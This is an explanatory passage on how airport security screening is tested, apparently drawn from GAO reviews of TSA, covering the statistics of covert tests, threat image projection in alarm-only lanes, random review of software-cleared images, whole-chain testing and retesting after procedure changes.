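TSA's 6,500 annual tests averaged about 15 for each of its nearly 440 airports. An airport that passed all 15 could still have been missing 18% of items like those used in the tests. The national total was large enough to give a fairly precise average, but there were too few tests per airport to rank them. Running more tests could not correct for screeners who recognised the testers.

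Splitting the tests by type of threat makes the results even less certain. If an airport divides 300 tests equally among ten kinds of threat, each kind gets only 30, and even with a perfect score, the true miss rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 10%. Repeating a test with the same item in the same lane adds less information than an independent test would, because the results are related.

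Detecting a change takes even more tests. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the hit rate has dropped from 90% to 85%, an airport would need about 680 tests before the drop and another 680 after it. Projection can supply that many tests within weeks, but covert testing cannot. An airport can use projection to follow trends in how people read images and reserve covert tests for what projection doesn't measure.

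### Lanes where software clears bags alone

Alarm-only viewing, in which screeners see only the images that the machine flags, changes what several of these tests measure. When threats are rare, it makes them more common among the images screeners see, by a factor of about the machine's hit rate divided by its false alarm rate. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, threats are about eight times as common. In principle this should make screeners readier to stop a bag, but if one bag in a million holds a threat, no screener would notice the change from one image in a million to one in 125,000.

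Projected threats affect a screener's expectations much more. Suppose an airport projects ten threats per 1,000 bags. When screeners view every image, these threats make up 1% of what they see. When they view only images that trigger an alarm, they see about 100 ordinary images, and threats make up 9% of the total if all ten projections still reach them. Hit rates would probably rise for that reason alone, and managers might credit the new software. The airport could keep projections at 1% of the images viewed, but it would then collect only about one result per 1,000 bags instead of ten.

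Screeners also lose practice with ordinary luggage, which they need when the software fails. They see a tenth as many harmless bags, and those bags are unusual because each contains something that set off a false alarm. Certification for an alarm-only lane should therefore include a test of full viewing, and the airport could add regular practice.

The most serious gap concerns the bags that software clears. Projecting a threat into an image that a screener is already viewing does not test whether the software would have shown the image to a screener. If screeners stop 90% of projected threats and the software finds 80% of real ones, the monthly report shows 90%, but the lane stops only 72% of real threats for search. If a fault reduces the software's hit rate to 60%, the lane stops 54%, and the report still shows 90%.

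One way to test people and machines together is to send test items through the whole chain. A tester places an imitation threat in a bag and records whether the software alarms, whether the screener upholds the alarm and whether the searcher finds the item. Besides its local testing programme, TSA runs independent "red team" tests that cover officers, procedures and technology together. GAO notes that these tests vary from airport to airport, which makes comparison difficult. To track its own performance over time, an airport also needs to repeat a fixed set of test items under similar conditions.

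Another remedy, suggested earlier, is to review cleared images at random, but how much this reveals depends on how common the missed items are. A hypothetical airport has 20 lanes, each handling 240 bags an hour for 16 hours a day. The software misses 20% of threats, screeners review 10% of the cleared images, and they spot half of the threats in them.

| Item | Share of bags that contain it | Software misses found by the review |
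|---|---|---|
| Small knife | 1 in 1,000 | About five a week |
| Bomb | 1 in a million | About one every three and a half years |

If the software began to miss twice as many knives, the weekly count would rise from about five to eleven, and managers should notice within a few weeks. The review would reveal almost nothing about missed bombs, so the airport must rely on planted test items for those.

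Reviewers who know that the software has cleared an image will expect to find nothing in it. The airport could insert artificial threats into some of these images to keep reviewers attentive and measure how many they find. It must also decide whether to hold the bag until the review is done, because a later review can measure the software's performance but can't stop a real threat.

### Reviewing the results and testing again

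A reviewer can trace a failure only if someone has recorded each step. Suppose an alarm-only lane receives 300 test items. The software alarms on 240, screeners send 216 of those to search, and searchers find 205. The lane has found 68% of the items, and a reviewer can see from the records that the software missed 60 of the other 95, screeners missed 24 and searchers missed 11.

In many places, the records omit the last step. In March 2014, for example, GAO recommended that TSA capture data on the secondary screening of passengers (GAO, *Transportation Security*). One person or office should be responsible for combining the records of alarms, screener decisions and searches, preferably one that managers do not reward for short queues.

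The reviewer also needs the power to make someone act. TSA used to send airports national recommendations based on local covert tests, but it neither required airports to carry them out nor tracked whether they had. By January 2017 it had a new programme in which airports wrote improvement plans from their own results and headquarters monitored progress. GAO closed its recommendation on this too.

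A new software version, alarm threshold or procedure can make old results unreliable even if nobody has failed a test. After any such change, the airport should repeat the whole-chain tests before relying on earlier figures.

Changes in procedure are easy to overlook because the equipment looks the same and every certificate remains valid. Officials at two airports told GAO that TSA had changed the steps for resolving a body-scanner alarm during new officers' introductory course, so instructors had to teach the change afterwards. At nine of the ten airports, officers read about some changes and signed a binder to confirm that they had done so. Officers said this did not ensure they understood how to apply the changes at the checkpoint. A few test bags in the first week after a change would show managers whether officers could apply it.
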